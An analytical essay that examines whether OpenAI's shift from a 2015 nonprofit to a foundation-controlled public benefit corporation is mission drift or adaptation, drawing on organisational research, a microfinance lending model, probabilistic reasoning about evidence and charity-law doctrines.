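# How to tell mission drift from legitimate adaptation at OpenAI

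## What OpenAI promised and how it changed, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders started it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Today it consists of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a very large business under it, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The foundation and the business have the same stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most paid work better than people do, benefits all of humanity.

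Critics call this history mission drift, meaning that OpenAI has moved away from its purpose, or from limits it promised to keep, without quite announcing it. OpenAI calls it adaptation, a change of method to serve the same purpose. OpenAI's strongest argument is that its goal never changed but turned out to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so keeping its 2015 structure would have meant giving up the goal. The critics' best reply is that the limits on profit and on who would govern AGI were the substance of what OpenAI promised the public, and that it loosened them once they got in the way of raising money from investors.

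### The changes in order

On 11 December 2015 Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. Donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. It said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish and share any patents with the world.

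Two copies of that announcement differ slightly, which complicates using it as a baseline for judging later conduct. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In that copy, the founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the sentence now reads "as possible". The two versions may have differed from the start, or OpenAI may have edited its page later; the page has no note explaining the difference.

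OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018, and much of the later argument goes back to it. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty, the loyalty a trustee owes a beneficiary, was to humanity. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped somebody else reach the goal. It made the unusual pledge that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also gave notice of a retreat from its 2015 position on publishing, saying it expected to publish less of its research in future for reasons of safety and security.

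On 11 March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions that it expected to spend on computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a set multiple of what they put in (100 times, for the first investors), and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that prominently warned them that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees. It planned to develop technology, not commercial products, and hoped to put off the question of how to earn a return until it had created safe AGI.

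The nonprofit board used its power most visibly on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive. O'Brien (2023) reported the board's stated reason, that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit in its announcement as the overall governing body for all of OpenAI's activities, which was evidently correct legally. But OpenAI soon told its staff that Altman would return with a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and he formally resumed the post on 29 November. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to keep his seat. The episode is good evidence that the board had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but it gives little reason to think the board could enforce a dismissal.

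On 27 December 2024 the board announced a plan that would have kept the nonprofit but ended its control of the business (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) presented the plan as a way to make the nonprofit sustainable and better funded. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff for work in health care, education and science. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that $6.6 billion of investors' funding from late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured.

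OpenAI withdrew the central part of that plan on 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the charity. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and the for-profit would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission. It still planned to remove the profit caps and have everyone hold ordinary stock.

OpenAI's recapitalisation, which changed who holds which claims on the company, closed on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general had secured 20 conditions. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control". He put the value of its shares at about $130 billion and promised an initial $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", meaning practical protection against AI's risks. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, kept its access to OpenAI's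 technology through 2032. According to Fortune (2025), that access includes any AGI models, once an independent panel has verified them.

Six months later, on 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the mission in the familiar words and listed five principles to guide the work, including democratization, resilience and adaptability. It did not mention the Charter, although the attorneys general had recently required the new corporation to adopt it.

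On 8 June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing, which lets regulators examine a company's finances before the public sees them. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the company had reached a valuation of $852 billion in March, after a $122 billion funding round. OpenAI set no timetable for the listing, explaining that some things were likely to be easier to do as a private company.

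In early December 2026 OpenAI is still private. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027, "if not sooner", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). OpenAI has since given up on listing in 2026 and is aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), though it has fixed no date. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. That same week Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reminded staff in a memo that a public company faces closer scrutiny of its business metrics, and told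 them that most projects should aim to show results within about six months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Many companies tighten up like this before a listing, so the memo is weak evidence about the mission, but it does show the kind of pressure that the nonprofit's controls now have to withstand.

### Who owns the company and who controls it

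When the recapitalisation closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares that would be.

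These percentages date from October 2025, and new investment dilutes existing shareholders. Earlier funding rounds had already cut Microsoft's share from 32.5% to about 27%, Calcalist reported. If all of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised by March 2026 bought new shares at the $852 billion valuation, and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have shrunk from 26% to about 22%. This is a rough calculation, not a figure from OpenAI.

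The Foundation's control does not depend on how many shares it owns. It holds special voting rights under which it alone appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board, and it can replace directors at any time. Press reports sometimes confuse control with ownership. Gioino, for example, writes that the Foundation "ceded 74% control" because it kept a 26% stake. That is wrong about control and misleading about ownership, since the nonprofit had never owned the other 74%. Press reports from 2023 put its earlier equity at about 2%, on top of its right to all profits above the caps. Its shareholding rose in 2025, but it lost its claim to those excess profits and much of its authority over the running of the business.

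The comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) shows most clearly how much authority was involved. The statement comes from opponents of the restructuring, including a former OpenAI employee and lawyers and advocates at two campaigning organisations. They have no motive to flatter the outcome, so their concessions carry some weight. The table summarises their account.

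| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Control at management level | A minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and can remove them; approval rights on safety and security |
| Where the mission outranks profit | Everywhere | Nowhere | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |
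| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity (reported) and all profits above the caps | About $30 billion (reported) | 26%, about $130 billion, and the warrant |

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the approval rights and can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On such matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission. On other matters, such as pricing or lobbying, they may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain judges this arrangement significantly worse than the old structure but substantially better than the 2024 plan, and both judgments seem right.

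Shareholders could weaken the Foundation's power to appoint directors because they can also dismiss them by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. A dismissal the Foundation opposes looks unlikely for now. If the Foundation voted its 26% against, the other holders would need about nine in ten of their own shares to reach two-thirds of the total, and Microsoft could block them by abstaining. Further dilution of the Foundation's stake would reduce the proportion they need.

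The overlap between the two boards is the more serious weakness. In October 2025 every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. A director who owes loyalty to the mission on one board and partly to shareholders on the other is poorly placed to dismiss himself. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors came to side with the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be nearly meaningless. Appointments in 2026 added both shared and separate directors. The OpenAI Foundation announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince had joined both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee but has only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. Inside Philanthropy (2026) found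 that the Foundation was still looking for an executive director in mid-2026, so its board had no independent chief of staff to rely on.

### End, means and constraint

An *end* is the result an organisation exists to bring about; OpenAI's is that AGI benefits all of humanity. A *means* is whatever the organisation does or uses to achieve that end, such as the for-profit company OpenAI set up in 2019. A *constraint* is a promised limit on how it may pursue the end, such as the cap on investors' returns. An organisation adapts, in this sense, when it changes its means but keeps the same end and respects its constraints.

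The two sides interpret the same facts differently, particularly on whether nonprofit control is a means to OpenAI's mission or a constraint on how OpenAI pursues it. OpenAI can point to its 2019 statement that it was committed to the mission "legally and personally" but "may update our implementation as the world changes". On that reading, the structure was always a means. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* treats control over how AGI is developed and governed as so important to the charitable purpose that removing it would breach the duty owed to the public and exceed OpenAI's legal powers. If control is a means, OpenAI was free to give up some of it for capital, provided the mission benefited. Weakening a constraint, however, counts as drift even when everyone involved still believes in the mission.

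The critics are right that nonprofit control was a promise, because in 2019 OpenAI had investors sign documents that put the Charter ahead of their financial interests and the nonprofit in charge. But OpenAI also reserved the right to revise its structure in the same 2019 announcement, and in October 2025 it weakened the nonprofit's control without ending it. Deciding whether that broke the promise or was a permissible revision requires evidence beyond the structure itself.

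Five tests help distinguish mission drift from legitimate adaptation, in this order: whether OpenAI kept the same goal while changing its means, whether it gave up speed for safety, whether it gave up revenue for the mission, whether it disclosed its changes and gave honest reasons for them, and whether the decision-makers gained personally.

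## How researchers define drift and tell it from adaptation

Researchers have studied mission drift in charities, large companies and banks for the poor, and they define it differently. Some mean a change in an organisation's purpose. Others mean a gap that outsiders notice between what an organisation does and what they thought it stood for. Economists who study very small loans look at which borrowers lenders stop serving. The definition matters for OpenAI because the same event, such as its 2025 recapitalisation, can count as drift under one definition and as ordinary strategy under another.

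### Changes of purpose and diversion of effort

Berlan (2016), in *Mission Change in Nonprofit Organizations*, lists "mission drift" as a synonym for mission change, which he defines as a shift in a nonprofit's fundamental public purpose. One way to look for such a shift is to compare mission statements over time. Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, did roughly this when they studied changes in the services and clients that nonprofits named in their statements. Anyone can repeat such a comparison, but it misses changes in behaviour when the wording stays the same. OpenAI has repeated some version of "benefits all of humanity" through every change of structure since 2018, so this method alone will reveal little about whether its mission has drifted.

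In *Change Can Be Good*, Tremblay-Boire (2014) says an organisation drifts when it diverts its resources and activities from its formal goals. She calls it programmatic drift when the organisation takes on programmes that don't fit its mission because it needs the income, and administrative drift when fundraising and administration displace its programmes. She expects an organisation with one or two dominant funders to be prone to programmatic drift, since those funders can dictate what it does. An organisation with many funders has more freedom but also more paperwork, so the risk shifts towards administrative drift.

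In 2011 Tremblay-Boire asked 52 Canadian charities, picked at random from the national register, about some of this. Fifteen said that at least one funder had tried to impose a new activity or alter an existing one. Only three complied, and one of them later went back to its old structure. The others refused or negotiated. The sample is small, and she recognises that charities may not like to admit giving in. Still, most of the charities under pressure say they resisted, so pressure from a funder is a poor measure of drift. Microsoft's large shareholding in OpenAI is a reason to look for drift, but it doesn't show that drift has happened. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, also names dependence on a resource provider as a cause of drift, and warns that governance safeguards will fail unless managers actively deal with the tension between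 commercial and social goals.

Drift can also happen without anyone deciding on it. The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which people transfer their attachment from an organisation's aims to the detailed behaviour its rules require (1957, as summarised by Tremblay-Boire). Keeping the organisation going gradually becomes the purpose. A laboratory that raised money to build safe AI would show goal displacement if its managers came to treat the next funding round as the goal. Warner and Havens (1968) described a different process, goal diversion, in which an organisation swaps a goal it cannot reach for one it can. If OpenAI lowered its definition of AGI until an existing product met it, that would be goal diversion.

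Minkoff and Powell (2006), again in Tremblay-Boire's summary, come closest to distinguishing drift from adaptation. They describe two kinds of drift. In accommodation, pressure from surrounding institutions makes an organisation more conservative. In proactive change, the organisation's own members make it more militant. They contrast both with reorientation, in which an organisation broadens its mission to survive in a changed environment without sacrificing the original intent. OpenAI in effect describes its own changes as reorientation.

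Testing such a claim means asking whether the original intent survived the broadening. This is easiest when an organisation has a narrow purpose. Tremblay-Boire imagines a food bank whose funder encourages it to offer career counselling, and one can check whether it still feeds as many people. OpenAI's purpose already covers everybody, so hardly any product falls outside it. The test is more useful for OpenAI's constraints, such as the cap on investors' returns, because they were specific enough for a breach to be clear.

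### Drift in the eyes of outsiders

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) shifted the definition of mission drift from the organisation itself to how outsiders see it. It defines drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what they consider central and distinctive about it.

Researchers explain mission drift as a sequence. An organisation faces conflicting and changing values from investors, regulators, staff and the public. Under that pressure, it begins to act inconsistently with its past. Outsiders notice the change and judge it on two scales: authenticity, or how well the action fits what the organisation claimed to be, and responsiveness, or how well it fits what the world around the organisation now demands. The scales are independent, so a company can seem both inauthentic and highly responsive.

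Grimes and colleagues expect outsiders' judgement of an inconsistent action to depend on whether it was coordinated, meaning that leaders designed and oversaw it, or came from employees or divisions acting separately. Outsiders tend to see coordinated actions as intentional, and so as an extension of the organisation's identity. Observers mostly saw Google's deliberate move into robotics and health as growth. General Motors, by contrast, let its brands' price ranges overlap until some Chevrolets cost more than its premium Cadillacs, and the brands came to look inauthentic.

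Actions can also change the core of the business model, such as what a company offers and to whom, or something peripheral, such as its supply chain. Core changes look more responsive. When office dress became casual, the clothing firm Liz Claiborne made only piecemeal adjustments and its performance declined, whereas Netflix went as far as making its own programmes.

Their theory also explains why some organisations change their core and others only their edges. Organisations short of money yield to the demands of whoever can supply it, and those with plenty to spare allow loosely disciplined experiments. Both are more likely to change their core than organisations whose resources roughly match their needs. OpenAI is hard to place because it has raised enormous sums but still depends on outside investors to carry out its plans.

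When outsiders perceive drift, organisations respond with what Grimes and colleagues call mission work. An organisation accused of inauthenticity may first play down what it did (containing), argue openly that the action fits its mission (justifying), or describe itself more broadly so that old and new activities both fit (abstracting), as Tesla Motors did when it became Tesla. If that fails, it changes its governance by tightening central control or separating the awkward activity from the rest, as Disney did by releasing films for adults under the Touchstone name. An organisation accused of unresponsiveness may set up visible structures that leave its core business alone, or present its record more favourably. If that fails, it may decentralise decisions or bring different people onto its board.

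OpenAI's restructuring followed that order fairly closely. The company first defended the December 2024 plan as good for the mission, and only later changed the plan's terms on control. But both a company adapting in good faith and a drifting company trying to limit the damage would have done this.

A more serious problem is that a definition based on perception favours companies with good public relations. A company's apparent drift would depend on how well it explained itself, so one that had betrayed its purpose could show little drift and a faithful one a lot. Grimes and colleagues partly concede this, saying it is unclear whether audiences' favourable judgments translate into benefits for society. They also illustrate their propositions with company stories but leave testing them to others.

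Grimes and colleagues argue that organisations often revise their identity to match what they have already done, whereas scholars had usually assumed that identity shapes actions. Facebook, for example, announced a new mission statement in response to public criticism. A company's conduct may therefore fit its *current* mission statement perfectly only because the company rewrote the statement. Judging whether OpenAI has drifted requires comparing its conduct with a statement from a known date, such as its 2015 announcement or its 2018 Charter.

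A gap between words and practice is not always a bad sign, even against a fixed baseline. Kodeih, Schildt and colleagues (2026), in *Social Purpose Formation and Evolution in Nonprofit Organizations*, followed one new nonprofit for five years through interviews, observation and its internal archives. The founders kept to an abstract vision of the future, while the volunteers, who worked with the people the organisation wanted to help, developed a more concrete idea of what it could achieve. The resulting conflict helped move the organisation towards a new statement of purpose that it could carry out. Kodeih and colleagues conclude that leaders keep a purpose from drifting while members keep it relevant. The study covers one small organisation, and OpenAI's staff cannot meet their beneficiaries in the same way, because those beneficiaries are everybody. It still suggests asking where a change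 began. A change that begins with people who have learned something about the beneficiaries' needs looks more like adaptation than one that begins with a funder's terms.

### Organisations with more than one mission

In their reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) object that Grimes and colleagues treat a mission as one purpose that everyone involved understands and accepts. Most organisations, they argue, pursue several goals, and drift means something different depending on how the goals fit together. If an organisation has a single mission, outsiders can judge fairly easily whether it has left it. If it keeps its missions in separate units, each unit has its own audience, and those audiences may disagree about whether a decision is faithful to the mission. If it blends its missions into a whole, there is no clear reference point for judging drift. Their example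 is a nanotechnology start-up that puts more effort into scientific research. Observers could say that it is drifting away from selling technology or that it is investing in future products.

Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied in *Beyond hybridity* (2020) that their original article had already dealt with this criticism, and it had indeed discussed organisations with competing values. But on the narrower question of the reference point, Varendh-Mansson and colleagues have the better argument, at least for a company like OpenAI. Its mission now comes first only in safety and security decisions, so an observer has to judge the release of a dangerous model by one standard and the price of a subscription by another.

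The two sides also disagree about how intention affects outsiders' reactions. Grimes and colleagues expect outsiders to forgive a coordinated departure more readily because it looks like strategy. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues cite research in which audiences punish clear, intentional departures more harshly than accidental ones. The reaction to OpenAI's December 2024 plan fits the second view better, since the plan was highly coordinated and central to the organisation, and it provoked organised opposition.

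Varendh-Mansson and colleagues add that earlier scholars saw drift as slow, unintentional and often recognised only in retrospect. If deliberate change also counts as drift, they say, it becomes hard to tell drift from strategic change, and the word loses its use. On the older definition, OpenAI's announced restructurings are not drift, because each was either adaptation or a knowing abandonment of its purpose. Drift in that sense would have to be found in smaller, unannounced decisions about staffing, release dates or what to publish. Critics of OpenAI generally use the word for both planned change and slow drift, which is reasonable as long as they look for documents and stated reasons in the first case and a trend over time in the second.

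Grimes and colleagues treat conflicting values as the pressure that causes inconsistent behaviour. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues think the conflict may protect an organisation with several goals, because groups that care about different goals stop any one goal from taking over. If so, an organisation in which nobody argues about the mission any more may be worse off than one in which people often do. For OpenAI, that would mean checking whether the people who put the mission ahead of revenue are still numerous enough, and have enough authority, to win an argument.

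They also mention that Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who pioneered small loans to the poor, criticised lenders in his field for becoming for-profit companies. His criticism receded, they write, as others argued that the field needed public capital to grow large enough to reach the people who needed loans. OpenAI has made nearly the same argument for its own restructuring. The fading of the criticism doesn't show that the argument is true, but economists who study these lenders have worked out what evidence would show whether it is.

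### What larger loans can mean

Microfinance institutions lend very small sums to people ordinary banks do not serve, and many state poverty reduction as their mission. Since poorer people tend to take smaller loans, researchers often use average loan size as a rough measure of how poor a lender's clients are, and treat a rising average as a sign of drift.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, applied that measure to 379 lenders in 74 countries. Neither the average loan nor the share of lending to individuals or city customers had risen, so they found no drift in the industry as a whole. Higher profit and higher cost per client were both associated with larger loans, and the link with cost was stronger. They note that the average may have held steady partly because lenders with smaller loans entered the data later.

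Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, argue that average loan size alone cannot show whether a lender has drifted, because a rising average has at least three explanations. The first is *progressive lending*, in which the lender raises the limit for borrowers who repay on time, so the same people borrow more as they prosper. Mersland and Strøm would count this as drift, though it is close to what the lender set out to achieve. The second is *cross-subsidy*, in which the lender takes on richer clients and uses the profit to reach more poor ones. Armendáriz and Szafarz reserve the term *drift* for the third, in which the lender finds richer clients profitable and crowds out the poor.

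Average loan size is a poor measure of mission drift, as an invented example shows. A lender starts with 100 poor borrowers who owe $100 each, and some years later its average loan has risen to about $167. More than one kind of change could explain that increase.

| | Loans of $100 to poor borrowers | Larger loans | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | None | $100 |
| Progressive lending | 67 | 33 of the original borrowers now borrow $300 | About $166 |
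| Cross-subsidy | 130 | 26 richer borrowers at $500 | About $167 |
| Drift | 60 | 12 richer borrowers at $500 | About $167 |

The cross-subsidy and drift rows have the same average and the same ratios. In both, the lender has five poor clients for every richer one, and half of its money goes to the richer group. Only the number of poor borrowers, 130 in the cross-subsidy row and 60 in the drift row, shows that the first lender has become more useful to the poor while the second has stopped serving some of them.

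A fall to 60 poor borrowers doesn't by itself show crowding out, which means that richer clients took capital or staff time that would otherwise have gone to the poor. The number might have fallen because a rival opened next door or because the region grew richer. Armendáriz and Szafarz warn that a lender in a region with few very poor people can appear to have drifted when it hasn't. In 2007 the average loan was $79 at Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and $450 at Banco Compartamos in Mexico, but Mexico is a much richer country. They write that if one judged by loan size alone, nearly every lender outside South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa would count as having abandoned its mission.

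Armendáriz and Szafarz then build a small model to work out when a lender would choose each course. They first show that the cost of processing loans does not by itself lead a lender to make larger ones. The cost reduces the number of loans it can make, but a lender that wants to reach as many people as possible still prefers small loans. So they add a second group of clients and let the lender care less about them.

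The lender has a fixed amount of capital, K. Serving a poor client costs γ₁, mostly in staff time, since the model lets the loan itself shrink towards nothing. Serving a richer client costs a net amount c, which covers the larger loan and the lower handling cost, minus whatever the lender earns from that client. (Armendáriz and Szafarz write c as γ₂ + s.) A poor client counts as 1 towards the mission and a richer client as δ, a weight between 0 and 1. With N₁ poor clients and N₂ richer ones, the lender maximises

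N₁ + δN₂, subject to K = γ₁N₁ + cN₂.

A dollar spent on poor clients advances the mission by 1/γ₁, and a dollar spent on richer clients advances it by δ/c. When c is positive, the lender therefore serves only the poor if c is greater than δγ₁, and only richer clients if c is less than δγ₁. When c is negative, richer clients bring in money that the lender can use to serve more of the poor.

Suppose a lender has $10,000 and spends $50 on each poor client and a net $30 on each richer one. It can reach 200 poor clients or about 333 richer ones. If it values a richer client half as much as a poor one, the 333 are worth about 167 poor clients, so it serves only the poor. If it values a richer client 0.8 times as much, they are worth about 267, so it serves only richer clients. If each richer client instead brought in a net $10, the lender could cross-subsidize by serving 100 of them to raise $1,000,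 enough to serve 20 more poor clients.

In that model, the lender that abandons the poor never changes its objective.

It gave richer clients a weight of 0.8 from the start, and they cost little enough to serve to make up for the lower weight. Drift in this sense requires only a mission loose enough to give some credit for serving people who are easier and cheaper to serve, not a change in goals.

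### Who the poor clients would be at OpenAI

At OpenAI, subscribers and business customers correspond to the richer borrowers. The poor clients correspond to the mission work that earns little and that revenue should therefore pay for: research on making advanced AI safe, the computing power for that research, access for people who cannot pay, and the OpenAI Foundation's grants. OpenAI defends its commercial business with a cross-subsidy argument, saying that the mission needs more capital than donors would give. To establish drift, critics have to show that the commercial work displaced the mission work.

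OpenAI's beneficiaries are much harder to count than a microfinance lender's. The lender has a list of clients, and someone who loses a loan knows it. OpenAI is meant to benefit all of humanity, including many people not yet born, and most of the benefit depends on a technology it has yet to deliver in the form its Charter describes. Nobody can count how many people would have been better off under a different policy.

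The weight δ is also hard to apply to OpenAI. A richer borrower is outside the group that an anti-poverty lender exists to serve, but OpenAI's paying customers are part of humanity. OpenAI can say that every useful product is part of the mission, which amounts to setting δ close to 1. In the model, a high δ is what allows a lender to leave the poor without noticing. Critics can reasonably reply that OpenAI promised to benefit *all* of humanity, and to do so safely, and that satisfied customers do not show that it has done either.

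Simple totals are also a misleading measure of safety research, because the need for it grows with the power of the systems a company builds. For the lender, 130 poor clients are better than 100, even though their share of all clients has fallen. But a company that doubles its safety research while its models become three times as hard to check meets less of the need than before. OpenAI's defenders will tend to cite totals and its critics shares, but neither figure means much without an estimate of how much safety research is needed.

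The workable substitute for a headcount is to look for cases in which commercial work and mission work competed for the same computing power, staff or time, and someone had to choose between them. These cases are less complete than a headcount, but they bear directly on whether commercial work is crowding out mission work.

### When a fact counts as evidence

A fact about OpenAI is evidence for adaptation over drift only if it is more likely under adaptation than under drift. Being consistent with adaptation is not enough, because most facts about a growing company are consistent with drift too.

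Suppose 100 companies adapted and 100 drifted, so the starting odds of adaptation are 1 to 1. Some fact, perhaps a costly delay for safety reasons, turns up at 60 of the companies that adapted and 30 of those that drifted. Of the 90 companies where it turns up, 60 adapted, so learning this fact about a company raises the probability that it adapted from 50% to 67%. In general, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the fact's probability under adaptation to its probability under drift. Here that ratio is 0.6/0.3, so the odds become 2 to 1.

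If a fact appears at 90 companies in each group, then 90 of the 180 companies where it appears adapted, and the probability stays at 50%. Raising a very large sum of money is probably close to this, since a company that needed capital for its mission and one that had come to care mainly about growth would both do it. A rising average loan size has the same problem.

People who start with different probabilities can use the same ratio. Someone who gives adaptation a 20% chance starts at odds of 1 to 4, and the fact with a ratio of 2 moves them to 1 to 2, or 33%. They still disagree with someone who started at even odds, but the fact has moved both toward adaptation. The probabilities behind the ratio are judgments, because no one has a sample of 200 companies like OpenAI. If the true figures were 0.5 and 0.4, the fact would raise the probability of adaptation from 50% to only 56%. Trying a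 range of values helps, and any conclusion that depends on one of them deserves less trust.

OpenAI's own statements usually have a likelihood ratio near 1. Reaffirming its mission is easy, so OpenAI would do it whether it was adapting or drifting. An admission that hurts the speaker is more informative, and so is a concession from an opponent, like the one in Not For Private Gain about the 2025 structure.

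Leaving out a possibility can also distort the result. Deliberate abandonment would often look like adaptation from outside, since a company that knowingly changed its purpose would plan the change carefully and explain it fluently. Suppose adaptation, drift and deliberate abandonment start out equally likely, and the probability of a well-coordinated change is 0.6 under adaptation, 0.3 under drift and 0.6 under abandonment. Observing such a change raises adaptation and abandonment to 40% each and lowers drift to 20%. Good coordination is therefore evidence against drift here, but it doesn't help distinguish adaptation from abandonment.

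The easiest mistake is to count linked facts more than once. In October 2025 OpenAI removed its profit caps, gave investors ordinary shares and made its business a public benefit corporation, in which the Foundation took a 26% stake. Someone who thought each of these four changes twice as likely under drift as under adaptation might multiply the ratios and get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, in favour of drift. But the changes were parts of one transaction and came together once OpenAI agreed to it, so they should get a single ratio. Five newspaper reports of the same leaked memo also count as one piece of evidence.

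Facts can also overlap in part, so the probability to use for a second fact is its probability given the first. Suppose a first fact has moved the odds to 2 to 1 for adaptation, and a second, considered on its own, has a probability of 0.6 under adaptation and 0.3 under drift. Treating the two as independent would raise the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability of adaptation. But if the second fact's probability given the first is 0.9 under adaptation and 0.75 under drift, the ratio is only 1.2, and the odds rise to 2.4 to 1, or about 71%.

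## How charity law separates a change of purpose from a change of method

Charitable gifts can last forever, but circumstances change, so American courts have two doctrines for adapting them. *Equitable deviation* lets a court alter how a charity carries out its purpose. *Cy près*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", lets a court replace the purpose itself, on much stricter conditions. OpenAI's restructuring falls naturally under equitable deviation if nonprofit control was only a method, and under cy près if control was part of the purpose.

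### The conditions for each kind of change

The New York Community Trust (2024) gives an early example of cy près from Reformation England, when it became illegal to say certain Catholic masses and hundreds of trusts that paid for them needed a new purpose. The classic approach was to ask whether the donor had a general charitable intention beyond the masses, then look for the purpose closest to the original.

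The usual modern reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* (2003), the American Law Institute's summary of trust law. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Brody's *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (2004) describes deviation as traditionally a rule about means and cy près as a rule about ends. The table follows her account of the conditions.

| | Deviation (section 66) | Cy près (section 67) |
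|---|---|---|
| What a court may change | How the trustees run the trust and, in the 2003 version, how they distribute its money | The charitable purpose itself |
| When | Circumstances the donor did not foresee hinder the purpose | The purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful |
| What may replace the old terms | Terms that further the original purpose | A purpose that reasonably approximates the original one |

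Some states have enacted similar rules. Under the Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* provision, for example, a court redirects the money to another use when a gift's purpose fails, instead of returning it to the donor.

"Wasteful" here applies to a fund far larger than its purpose needs, but not to a purpose that somebody considers less valuable than another. In 1975 Beryl Buck left about $10 million in oil shares for the benefit of Marin County, one of the richest counties in the United States. Ten years later the shares were worth $400 million, and the trustee asked to spend some of the income in the wider San Francisco Bay area. California's attorney general opposed the request and the court refused it, because the trustee could still spend all the money effectively in Marin. John Simon, a law professor, thought the court should have asked what Buck would have done if she had known how much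 she was giving away.

OpenAI's defence also depends on unexpected growth, since its costs rose beyond anything its founders had planned for. Under the Buck court's reasoning, such growth doesn't justify a new purpose, though it might well justify a new method.

Brody warns that the line between purpose and method is not always clear, and much depends on how a court describes the purpose. In one Massachusetts case, a donor left money for men from a very small church to study at Harvard. The judges opened the fund to women and to people outside the church, but kept the requirement to study at Harvard. Apparently nobody disputed that the donor's aim was to benefit Harvard. If the judges had described the aim as helping the church's young people, they might have let the students attend any university. OpenAI and its critics similarly disagree about what OpenAI's purpose was.

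### Why a corporation's board may have more freedom

OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, not a trust, and the Restatement covers only part of a corporation's money. A gift for a specific purpose, such as research on one disease, counts as a trust even when a corporation receives it, but gifts for the charity's general purposes and income from sales do not.

Katz (2005), in *Let Charitable Directors Direct*, argues that directors should be free to change a charity's course. In most states, he writes, a majority of the board can amend the articles of incorporation (the corporation's founding legal document), including the statement of purposes, and can then spend general funds on the new purposes. He thinks this gives donors a useful choice, because someone who wants a fixed purpose can set up a trust or restrict the gift. He accepts that the rule creates problems for donors who don't know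 the difference. Brody worries that stricter rules may make it legally safer for directors to continue a failing mission than to change it.

Katz's argument is strongest for donors like OpenAI's early backers, who included some of the most sophisticated investors in the country. It is weaker for the public, which gave OpenAI its tax exemption and had no chance to attach conditions to it.

Some judges have been much less willing to trust directors. In 1999 the Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital, which had been losing patients and revenue for years, wanted to sell its main building and open clinics in neglected neighbourhoods. A New York trial judge refused permission and described turning away from a charity's central mission as "a carefully chosen option of last resort". The judge thought the board had not made a reasoned study of whether the hospital could survive. That standard is partly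 procedural, so directors can fail it even with a good plan.

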